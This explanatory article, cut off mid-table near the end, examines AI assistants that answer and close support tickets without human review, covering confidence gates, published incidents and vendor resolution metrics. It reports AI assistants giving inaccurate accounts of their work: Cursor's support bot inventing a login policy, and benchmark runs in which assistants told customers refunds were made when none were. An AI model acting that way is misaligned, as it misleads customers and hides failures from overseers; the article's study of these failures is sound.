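# When an AI assistant may answer and close support tickets without human review

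## What does it mean to send an AI answer and close a ticket without review?

Most customer support teams use software that records each customer's question or complaint as a ticket, which stays open until a person or program marks it as solved. Companies now connect this software to AI assistants built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An assistant can draft a reply for an employee to read. It can also write to the customer directly, and in some companies it can pay a refund or order a new bank card.

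Automatic sending means that the AI's answer reaches the customer without a person reading it first. Automatic closing means that the AI or a timer marks the ticket as solved without a person deciding to. Under prior review, a person reads the AI's draft and approves, edits or rejects it before it goes out. Escalation means passing a ticket from the AI to a person.

### The life of one ticket

Suppose a parcel arrives nine days late and the customer writes to the shop asking for a refund. The software first identifies what the message is about and finds the order. A language model can't reliably state this shop's refund rules on its own, so the software searches the company's documents for the relevant passage, a step called retrieval, and adds it to the model's input along with the order data. The model then drafts an answer from that material.

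At some point in this sequence, the system decides whether a person should take over, and the timing affects which problems it can catch. The research prototype in *ShopEase* (2026) identifies the intent, collects the context, retrieves the policy, decides whether to escalate, and then writes the response. A check at that point can catch a missing policy but not a bad sentence in the response, which hasn't been written yet. The prototype has a separate "reflection" stage after the response.

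Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, uses an assistant that works in much the same way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handles the question "Where is my card?" The assistant retrieves the tracking data, compares the delivery status with the expected dates and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether there is a concierge or whether it is a PO box. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the assistant offers a new card, which it can order using a tool.

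In the late-parcel case, the matching action is the refund. The answer then goes out, and a waiting period begins. Zendesk, a widely used support program, ends a ticket in two steps, as its *What is the difference between a Solved ticket and a Closed ticket?* explains. A solved ticket can still reopen, but a closed one is permanently locked, so a customer who replies to it starts a new follow-up ticket. By default, a timer closes solved tickets after four days. A company can set the delay from one hour to 28 days but can't switch the timer off.

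A company can automate the earlier step too. Zendesk's *How to solve a ticket automatically after a certain amount of time* describes a rule that marks a ticket as solved once it has waited more than 48 hours for the customer. If the assistant asks for a photo of the parcel label on Friday evening and the customer is away for the weekend, the ticket is marked as solved on Sunday evening and locks on Thursday. Nobody at the shop makes a decision, and no AI takes part in closing the ticket.

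### Sending, acting and closing

Handling a ticket involves three separate decisions: whether to send the answer, whether to carry out an action such as a refund, and whether to close the ticket. A company can automate any of them and leave the others to staff.

AI assistants often send answers to customers without being able to make changes for them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an assistant at T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme. All seven of its tools are read-only, so it can look up a customer's bonus but cannot pay one. Similarly, the first version of Nubank's card assistant could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Nubank later added a tool for ordering cards.

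A system can also have a separate rule for taking actions. The system in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) carries out a step in the support staff's internal software only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it leaves the step to the operator. Closing a ticket, by itself, requires only the 48-hour timer.

The failures also differ. A wrong answer misinforms the customer. If the assistant promises a refund that the shop's policy excludes, the customer may plan around the money before the shop corrects the mistake.

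A wrong action changes something outside the conversation, sometimes more than once. Language models may repeat a command when the first attempt seems to have failed, so Gupta and colleagues build every action tool so that a second identical call has no further effect. Otherwise, a customer could be refunded twice for one late parcel. They also allow the assistant to confirm an outcome only after the system has reported success. This guards against the assistant sending a polite message that describes the policy accurately but confirms a refund that never went through.

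A wrong closure is harder to notice than the other two errors. It sends no false statement and moves no money, but it removes the request from the queue, and the company counts it as a success in its statistics. It can also hide the other two errors, because staff would have noticed them in an open ticket. Stoianov and colleagues note that a closed conversation is not necessarily resolved, so they track repeat contact separately.

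For the late parcel, a shop might let the assistant explain the delay on its own, but hold the refund for a person's approval and keep the ticket open until the customer confirms. Clark writes in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI in Customer Support Is 'Doing Great'* that human review queues are becoming standard for refunds above a certain amount.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the lightest use of AI, an employee still handles the conversation. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code; now they type a prompt. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the tools cut case handling time by 64%. An adviser can still stop any error they recognise, in the wording or in the action, but can miss a wrong fact from the AI that they had no reason to doubt.

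When a person reviews every draft before it is sent, the AI does the writing and the person decides whether to approve it. The reviewer can in principle catch every mistake before it reaches the customer, but in practice this depends on how carefully people read after dozens of plausible drafts in a day. Review also puts a hard limit on volume because, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the system can go no faster than its reviewers.

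In a system with a confidence gate, software gives each answer a score meant to express how likely it is to be correct. Answers that score at or above a chosen threshold go straight to the customer, and the rest go to a person. Coverage is the share of all answers sent without review. Accuracy here means the share of those unreviewed answers that are correct.

An invented example shows how the two conflict. The shop receives 100 tickets, the AI drafts an answer to each, and 85 of the drafts are right.

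| Threshold | Sent without review (coverage) | Wrong answers sent | Accuracy of sent answers | Drafts for a person | Of these, already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (100%) | 15 | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80 (80%) | 5 | 94% | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 60 (60%) | 2 | 97% | 40 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 spares three customers a wrong answer, but it gives reviewers 20 more drafts to read, 17 of which are correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the effort of a review. Two wrong answers still score high enough to be sent without review. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct.

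A company can also let the assistant send every answer and have people check a random sample afterwards, which is called a sampled audit. The audit comes too late to keep a wrong answer from the customer, although a correction may still help, so its main benefit is to later tickets. T-Tech does roughly this, except that its assistant can also hand a conversation to an operator. The audit gave T-Tech error rates it would not otherwise have known. In the first 25 days after launch, assessors found consultation errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed consultations, or 12%. Most of these errors are probably minor, because Stoianov and colleagues put the rate of critical errors at 0.7% in an earlier sample of 722 conversation segments.

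Teams can also use reviews of this kind to train the assistant. The T-Tech team used an assessment of 674 answers to derive 14 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the assistant had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. They built ten of the checks into the model's training. On a test set of past conversations, an automated judge then flagged 8.1% of written answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, down from 12.3%.

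Last, a company can send every AI answer without reviewing any of them, even afterward. Staff then can't prevent an error or its repetition until a customer complains forcefully enough to get their attention. To an outsider, this arrangement looks the same as the audited one.

The phrase "human in the loop" is used for different arrangements. Alves and Vermeersch use it for a system in which a reviewer sees every answer. Gupta and colleagues use it for one in which the assistant answers customers by itself and transfers a conversation when the case falls outside its routines, data is missing or its confidence is low. When a vendor uses the phrase, a buyer should ask who, if anyone, reads each answer before it goes out.

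### How much support already runs without review

The highest figures come from companies that sell the software. In *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026), Zendesk head Tom Eggemeier says that AI resolves 80 to 90% of support interactions at the firm's most advanced customers. Salesforce (2026) reports an average of 76% for Fin, the assistant it acquired in September along with more than 30,000 client companies. *What Percentage of Customer Service Chats Can AI Chatbots Resolve?*, by Comm100, also a vendor, puts the share at 44.8% of chats.

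Companies that use these systems to support their own customers report a similar range. Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of all support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before, according to analysts cited in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). In a randomized test, T-Tech's assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot it replaced.

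These numbers measure different things. Airbnb's figure covers every kind of traveller problem, T-Tech's covers one referral programme, and Eggemeier picked the best customers. Vendors also have their own rules for what counts as resolved. None of the percentages gives the share of answers that were correct.

Few organisations have fully automated the path from a customer's question to a completed action. Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make it work* (2026) cites a survey by the vendor Talkdesk in which 98% of organisations had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% combined AI agents with coordination across departments to resolve a request from end to end. However, in a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task on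 their behalf.

### The case for automation

The most obvious benefit of automation is less waiting. T-Tech gives its assistant 90 seconds to respond, and at least 95% of responses met that limit on every day of monitoring. An assistant can also work at night and in languages that the staff don't speak. Atlassian, another vendor, says that the AI used by its client Leadership Circle, a training company, answers around the clock in 21 languages. These two benefits depend on automatic sending. If a person has to approve every draft, a refund request sent at eleven in the evening waits for the morning shift, however fast the model wrote the reply.

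Saving labour depends less on skipping review, as L'Oréal's 64% shows, but the saving is larger when nobody has to read the routine cases. T-Tech's assistant cut operators' time per customer by 30% compared with the old bot. Airbnb's support cost per booking fell 17% in a year, which the analysts attribute largely to AI. Evidence of savings across the industry is weaker. In *AI trends for 2026 in customer support*, Bejgui, who works for a vendor with little reason to advertise the number, cites a Gartner survey from July 2026 in which only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns from AI.

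Closing tickets without review can also change what support staff do. Atlassian reports that its customer Leadership Circle had 65% fewer tickets to handle by hand and moved staff into coaching clients and selling to them. This is a vendor's account of a customer's success, but it is plausible, because an employee who no longer answers 700 login questions a month has more time for customers with unusual problems.

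An unreviewed answer is not always worse. At T-Tech, experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new assistant's interactions and in 25.9% of the old bot's, though a comparison with human operators would be more informative. Nubank made such a comparison for customer satisfaction, using a survey that asks customers whether they would recommend the service. The AI scored between 1 and 10 points below expert human staff in four of its five uses, and 24 points below in the fifth, debt management. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of correctness, however, because a friendly answer can please a customer even if it is wrong.

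Half of the customers in Gartner's survey found service easier when companies use generative AI, and 87% said it was essential that a company using it also offer a way to reach a person. Being able to reach a person helps customers who can see that something has gone wrong, but it does little for a customer who believes a confident but mistaken answer about the refund policy.

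## What has gone wrong when nobody checked the answer?

Jake Moffatt believed an answer of this kind from Air Canada's chatbot. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the chatbot about "bereavement fares", the reduced fares the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the family. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because it ended in a published ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

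### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Air Canada's chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced bereavement rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule.

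Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and another for the return flight on 16 November, then applied for the discount on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and noted the problem so the company could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't refund the difference. It later argued that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

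Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars at the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure, that its tariff (the contract terms for passengers) ruled out the claim, and that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the last argument "a remarkable submission", because Air Canada was in effect saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

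The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada's best argument was against reliance, because the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada never submitted the relevant terms.

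On 14 February 2024 Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Business Law Today notes that the order is not a court decision. The sum was trivial for an airline, but Moffatt had to pursue it for 15 months.

An employee reviewing the draft before it was sent would probably have caught the error, because anyone who knew the fare rules or clicked on the link would have seen the contradiction. However, Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether Moffatt could claim it after travelling. If the representative didn't mention this, a human gave Moffatt a true answer that left out an essential condition.

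Omissions like this are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements. Suppose a shop accepts returns for only 14 days, and its assistant tells a customer that she can return a coat for a full refund but doesn't mention the deadline. A reviewer who compares the answer with the policy finds nothing false in it. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to think about what the customer will do next, such as wait three weeks for a birthday to find out whether the coat fits.

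### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, was logging users out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a user who asked about this received an email from "Sam", an AI system, describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. According to eWeek, the email called "one device per subscription" a core security feature.

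The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, which many programmers read, and some customers reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." In the same post, which Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces, he said the company had recently changed its session security and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. According to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, Anysphere found and fixed a bug that affected slow connections, announced refunds and began labelling AI-written support replies. Goldman gives no figure for the cancellations, so the cost to the company is unclear.

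PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses the word "confabulation" for errors in which a system lacks the answer and produces something that sounds right instead. The invented login policy fits this description well, since many subscriptions limit the number of devices. A customer has no way to tell an invented rule from a real one when both come from the company's own support address.

The email could also deprive the engineers of a useful bug report. It presented the bug the user was reporting as intended, so a customer who believed it had no reason to write again.

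A reviewer who knew Cursor's subscription rules would almost certainly have stopped the email, because whether customers can use a product on two computers is a basic question. But a new employee or an outside contractor might not have known the rules and might have found the explanation as plausible as the customer did.

Some errors would get past even an experienced support employee. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported a weakness in Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. According to *Generative AI customer service creates a control problem*, the consultancy Okoone's account of several such incidents, Anthropic's automated system rejected the report as outside the company's "current threat model", the set of attacks it tries to defend against. In fact, Anthropic had released a fix nine days before Wiz wrote. The error probably did little practical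 harm, since the fix already existed, but it gave the researchers a false account of the company's position. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to know about that month's security patch.

### Wrong actions on customers' accounts

Okoone also describes a Swiss company that lost its account with an AI provider and, after getting it back, found most of its data missing. The story comes from Computerworld's *Using AI to automatically cancel customers?* (18 December 2025). The company was Wicked Design, a cybersecurity firm, and the provider was Anthropic. According to Briefly's summary of the article, chief executive Tom Hoffman received an automated alert that Anthropic had cancelled the firm's whole account for unspecified policy violations. He posted about it on LinkedIn and alerted contacts at Anthropic, including its head of product legal.

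Anthropic restored the account within a day and apologised for what it believed was an error by an automated system. Hoffman then logged in and reported that about 80% of the firm's projects and data were missing. Anthropic's automated support reply expressed sympathy but offered no clear way to recover the data.

In this case, a system that enforces usage rules disabled the account, and automated support became involved only afterwards. The case still matters for support because an assistant that can change accounts could do similar damage. Prior review might well have prevented the cancellation, since Anthropic reversed it so soon after investigating.

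A similar case from April 2026 gives less reason for confidence in review. Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records that employees lost access to important workflows and data. According to the notice that NDTV quotes, Anthropic's staff had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings" before the company revoked access. Belo's technology chief, Molina, who complained publicly on X, described the suspension as a false positive. Tom's Hardware reports that access returned after 15 hours. If the notice was accurate, a person checked the decision and approved it, but the notice may have been standard text that reveals little about how closely anyone looked.

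The evidence that sales or support assistants themselves take wrong actions is weaker. Techdirt's *Verizon ‘AI’ ‘Personal Shopper’ Assistant Ripping Customers Off With Weird Unwanted Charges* relays Reddit posts by customers of the American phone company Verizon, who wanted simple changes to their accounts and ended up with services they hadn't requested. These are complaints from strangers, passed on by a writer openly hostile to the company, and they don't establish how often the assistant caused the charges. If the posts are accurate, an employee should be able to catch such errors easily by comparing the customer's request with the order before it goes through.

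### One faulty source, many customers

Air Canada's chatbot may not have invented the bereavement rule it gave Moffatt, although PYMNTS describes the rule as fabricated and people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing things. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It could have been an older system that selected from replies written by employees.

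If so, the error was in the script, and every passenger who asked the same question could have received the same wrong answer. The ruling doesn't give the number who did. An employee noted the problem in February 2023, three months after Moffatt's chat, and only because Moffatt had kept a screenshot.

An assistant that retrieves text from a company's documents can repeat an error in them to every customer who asks. Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update one help page. If 40 customers a day ask about returns and the assistant relies on that page, it will have given 840 wrong answers after three weeks, even though each one matches the page. A human agent who misremembers the rule misleads only their own customers, and a colleague may overhear and correct the mistake.

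Reviewing every answer before it is sent is an inefficient defence here. A reviewer who works from the outdated help page will approve all 840 answers, and one who knows the new rule will have to correct the same sentence repeatedly until someone fixes the page. Having a person check the page whenever the policy changes would take less work. An invented answer such as Sam's is different, since there may be no faulty document to fix and the next customer may get another explanation altogether.

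### No way back to a person

A wrong answer does less harm if the customer can easily dispute it. In several of these cases, the official way to do so didn't work. Belo could formally appeal only through an online form, and Tom's Hardware notes that many other users claimed to have submitted the same form for months without success. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, describes the suspension of about 70 colleagues' accounts and calls the form "a black hole". The post is anonymous, but it matches Belo's experience.

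The same thing can happen over a minor technical problem. Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the start-up Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that she kept getting an error message in Cursor with instructions to try again in a few minutes. Support sent her the same canned reply several times, which she thought was probably AI-generated. It didn't solve the problem, and she stopped using the product. Each reply may have looked reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who saw only the latest draft could have approved it. To catch the failure, a reviewer would need to read the whole conversation and notice that the customer had already tried the suggested solution.

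Automatic closing makes this worse, because the same assistant may handle the customer's follow-up ticket and repeat its answer from the same source. Human review of the first answer won't catch every error, so the customer also needs a way to reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

Regulators have worried about this since at least 2023, when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined how bank chatbots affect customer service in *Chatbots in consumer finance*. In October 2026 New York City proposed a rule that would let customers choose to speak to a person and bar systems from repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that Samuel Levine, the city's consumer protection commissioner, accused companies of using technology to "ignore customer complaints,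 stymie refunds, and avoid fixing building errors".

People call this pattern a "doom loop". *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, reports that the city cited new research on the subject by the group and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy. Levine's accusation concerns corporate behaviour in general, including practices older than AI. A company that wants to avoid paying refunds can also make its human call centre hard to reach.

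### What customers report in surveys

Surveys cover many more customers than the published incidents do, though they measure something else. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics in which nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI use in general. Small gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question, so it is hard to judge how precise the figure is or what people understood by "benefit".

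Even with those details, the result would not be an error rate. A customer may report no benefit when the assistant correctly refuses a refund. Moffatt might have called the chatbot very helpful if asked on the day of the chat. The Gartner survey in which half of customers found service easier with generative AI also doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

Small blames the companies more than the chatbots, and argues that companies that measure success by how well they keep customers away from staff end up trapping people in loops. This is plausible and fits Warrick's experience, but the Qualtrics figure doesn't test it. A survey that did would have to compare companies that use similar assistants but measure success differently.

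### What published cases cannot show

The reports of these incidents don't include the total number of answers the AI gave, so they can't be used to calculate error rates. Goldman reports one false explanation from Sam but not how many emails Sam sent that month, so readers can't tell from the article whether Cursor's support was unusually unreliable. Many serious mistakes can also go unreported. At T-Tech's critical error rate of 0.7%, a company that handles 10,000 similar conversation segments a month would make about 70 such errors, most of which would never appear in a newspaper.

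The customers in the published cases were also unusually well placed to complain. Moffatt kept a screenshot and was willing to argue a case without a lawyer. Cursor's customers are programmers who spend time on the forums where the story spread, Hoffman had contacts inside Anthropic, and Molina could draw public attention to the suspension. Someone who wrongly loses a $15 refund is unlikely to go to such trouble. If they accept the answer, the company has no complaint to investigate, and if they give up in frustration, the ticket may look like one the assistant solved. Warrick's case became public only because she described it to a reporter who was already writing about Cursor.

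Errors that a company catches itself are also missing. When an employee finds a wrong answer in a sampled audit and sends the customer a correction the same afternoon, there is usually no story to report. So although customers or outside researchers exposed the mistakes described here, this doesn't show that internal checks are useless.

The cases don't show that people would have done better. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* covers Sam's invented policy, but a human agent who misquotes a refund rule over the phone falls outside the database's scope. A fair comparison would give similar tickets to the assistant and to employees, and have assessors grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

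## Does a customer's silence show that the problem is solved?

Grading answers takes staff time, whereas support software automatically reports the share of tickets that the AI resolved. A large part of that share can be tickets where the customer read the answer and never wrote back. Some of these customers had what they needed, but their tickets look the same as those of customers who phoned instead, gave up, or believed a wrong answer and won't find out until the refund fails to arrive.

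### What vendors count as solved

Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines two kinds of resolution for Fin, the assistant that Intercom developed and Salesforce now owns. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies positively to the last answer, for example with "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for a person or writing that the answer didn't help. According to Fin's billing page, 24 hours of silence are enough. Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count, because the customer hasn't received an answer yet. The reported resolution rate includes both kinds.

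Fin also reports a looser figure called deflection, which includes customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting negatively to one. A company that measures success by deflection therefore counts a conversation as successful even if the customer writes "that's wrong" and closes the window.

Zendesk introduced its current resolution categories on 18 May 2026. If the AI answers and the customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. It calls the ticket a verified resolution if the model's assessment is positive and a contained resolution if not. Despite the name, a verified resolution doesn't require the customer to confirm that the problem is solved.

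| Category | Evidence required | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed (Fin) | A positive reply to the last answer | Whether the answer was true |
| Assumed (Fin) | An answer, then 24 hours without a request for help | Why the customer stopped writing |
| Verified (Zendesk) | An answer, 72 hours without follow-up, and a conversation that a model judges satisfactory | Anything outside the conversation, such as whether the refund arrived |
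| Contained (Zendesk) | An answer and no follow-up, but the model's check failed | Whether the customer found help elsewhere |

Suppose the customer with the late parcel gets a useless answer at six on Friday evening and writes again at nine on Monday morning. Fin records an assumed resolution on Saturday evening and removes it on Monday if she replies in the same conversation. Zendesk waits 72 hours, so it hasn't yet counted a resolution when she replies. If she phones the shop on Monday instead, neither system necessarily connects the call to the original ticket. Under its rules before May, Zendesk counted one customer's visits through several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions.

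Even a confirmed resolution depends on software interpreting the customer's reply correctly. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) reports that a small model tested for this task recognised 91% of the messages that Intercom's larger model had labelled as negative feedback. This figure measures agreement between the two models and is weak evidence of how often either is right. The researchers acknowledge that if the model misreads a reply, Fin might stop helping a customer who still needs it, and Intercom would charge the client for a failed resolution.

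A customer can also sincerely confirm that an answer worked and be wrong. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, a request on Intercom's user forum, Osmundsen (2026) points out that people may discover only later that the solution didn't work.

### How the definition moves the figure

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 1,000 tickets. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 500 the customer doesn't reply, and 200 go to a person. The reported resolution rate is 80%, which counts the 500 tickets without a reply as resolved.

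Now suppose that 30% of the silent customers still have the problem. That is 150 people, so the AI really solved 650 tickets, or 65%. More generally, if *q* is the share of silent customers whose problem remains and every confirmation is correct, then

true rate = (300 + 500 × (1 − *q*)) / 1,000.

The result is 80% if every silent customer is satisfied and 30% if none is. The dashboard would show 80% in both cases.

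The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In July 2026 Intercom stopped counting those in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, for example because the client had told it to pass that topic to staff. Fin's help page illustrates the change with a company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, could answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500), although customers receive the same answers. The "automation rate", which divides by all 1,000 conversations, stays at 25%.

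The new denominator is a defensible way to measure how Fin performs when it gets a chance to answer. But it leaves out customers who ask for a person before they ask a question, and some of them may do so because of an earlier bad answer. It also makes comparisons over time harder. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% when Fin had about 7,000 client teams, and Salesforce's more recent average is 76%. Some of that increase could come from the new definition.

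Zendesk's automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions. It now includes contained ones as well, and Zendesk warns clients in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that their rate may rise as a result. In the invented example, suppose the model's check passes all 300 confirmed tickets and 400 of the 500 silent ones. The rate is 70% under the old formula and 80% under the new one, and the difference comes from the 100 silent tickets that failed Zendesk's check. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, so clients can find the stricter number on their invoices.

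### How often is silence a failure?

No published study appears to have measured how often assumed AI resolutions are false. The 30% in the example is a placeholder, and a company can't replace it with a figure from the literature.

The nearest measurement comes from chats with human agents. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied customers who typed a question while waiting in a queue and wrote nothing after an agent replied. Such a customer may have read the reply and left satisfied, or given up before it came, and the timestamps are the same either way. These ambiguous cases made up 3% to 70% of conversations at 17 companies, with an average of 22%. At one American telecommunications company, a model trained to tell the two groups apart from the text classified 51.8% of the ambiguous customers as having left without being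 served. As far as the researchers know, companies count all these ambiguous cases as served.

That percentage doesn't apply to AI support. An assistant replies in seconds, so fewer customers leave before getting an answer, but more may leave because of the answer they get. Automated phone menus are a closer parallel because no person takes part, though the technology and its failures are different. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of customers abandon these menus.

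Users of Fin disagree about the size of the problem. Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, reports that many conversations assumed resolved at their company were not, usually when the question was complex or personal. In August evidueMaker (2026), who was considering building an auditing product, asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether anyone had checked how often customers do this. None of the replies included a measured rate. One participant had audited Fin at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. They mostly blamed customers who hadn't followed the instructions or disliked a correct answer.

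These posts are anecdotes from people with different products and customers, so we can't tell from them whether the rate is 2% or 20%. The auditor's explanation also shows how much the rate depends on what "solved" means. If customers regularly fail to follow accurate instructions, their problems remain even though the answer was correct.

### Who gains when silence counts as success?

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, confirmed or assumed. If a customer asks for a person, the company normally earns nothing from that conversation. If the customer leaves in frustration without asking, the client still pays, according to Fin's billing page. In the invented example, the client would pay $792 for 800 resolutions. If none of the 150 dissatisfied customers returned to their original conversation, $148.50 of that would be for failures, and the client would be paying $1.22 for each problem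 solved.

This gives a vendor a financial reason to discourage customers from replying and to make a human hard to reach. The client's support manager may have the same incentive, because a high automation rate looks good in a quarterly report and a ticket takes no staff time if the customer doesn't reply.

Intercom argues that charging per resolution ties its revenue to Fin's performance. This is true compared with charging for every message, since Intercom loses the fee when a customer writes that the answer failed. Intercom also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. When Fin detects frustration, it passes the customer to a person by default, and Intercom doesn't charge the client for that. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* makes a similar case. Zendesk's rules first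 check that the AI handled a genuine request from start to finish, and a model then assesses the whole conversation.

These are real protections, but the deduction works only if the customer comes back to the same thread. Gartner found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Many of the rest will presumably phone, send a new email or give up, and none of these cancels the charge. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, has a weaker rule. It charges $0.70 for either type of resolution and treats any message sent after 24 hours as a new conversation, so a complaint sent after that doesn't reverse the earlier resolution.

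Some of Intercom's exceptions are hard to reconcile with the word "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a client can have Fin collect information before it transfers a customer. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying during this step, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, even though the customer has said explicitly that the answer was not enough.

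A reply from the client's own staff doesn't cancel the charge either, unless the customer had asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum thread by bosbeest complaining about this rule, Intercom corrected its earlier statement that such a reply would prevent the charge. If an employee notices a wrong answer and corrects it before the customer asks for more help, the record can still count the AI's answer as a success.

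### Can a second model check the outcome?

Zendesk's check seems to address this problem, because it doesn't assume that silence means the issue is solved. Its usefulness depends on whether a model can recognise a failure by reading the conversation.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often an assistant falsely tells a simulated customer that it has completed a task. In the benchmark, tau2-bench, one program plays the customer and the assistant makes changes in a test database. Advani compared what the assistant told the customer with what the database recorded. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures, about 6% of all runs, the assistant's last message claimed that it had completed the task. For example, it might say that a $686 refund was on the customer's card when the database contained no refund.

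Advani then asked five language models to read a sample of the runs and decide whether the assistant had succeeded. The study scored how well they told successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.65 under any set of instructions, even with the full task specification. The models tended to believe confident closing messages. Customers are likely to believe them too, so the failures that a model misses may be the same ones that customers stay silent about.

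Advani's results don't establish an error rate for Zendesk, whose help page doesn't identify the model or give its accuracy. The judges Advani tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best models now available. But even a stronger judge couldn't confirm from the messages alone that an action took place, because a sentence about a refund looks the same whether or not the money was sent.

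A grading rule can also assume what it is supposed to test. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric for a language model to grade calls with human agents. For customer experience, the absence of complaints counts in the agent's favour, and a neutral ending gets a "yes". This is fair to employees, who shouldn't lose marks because a customer is quiet. But if a company used the same rule to verify assumed resolutions, it would be treating the customer's silence as evidence that the problem was solved.

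### What a gate learns from silence

An inflated number on a dashboard may do little harm by itself, but the risk grows when a company uses the same records to decide which answers the AI can send without review.

In an invented example, a shop reviews 100 past tickets for each of two standard answers to customers who are missing a refund. One answer tells the customer to complete a long claims form. The other gives the refund's date and amount and invites the customer to reply if the refund isn't on their bank statement.

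| Answer | Customer confirms | Silent | Customer asks for more help | Recorded success | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long claims form | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 45% |
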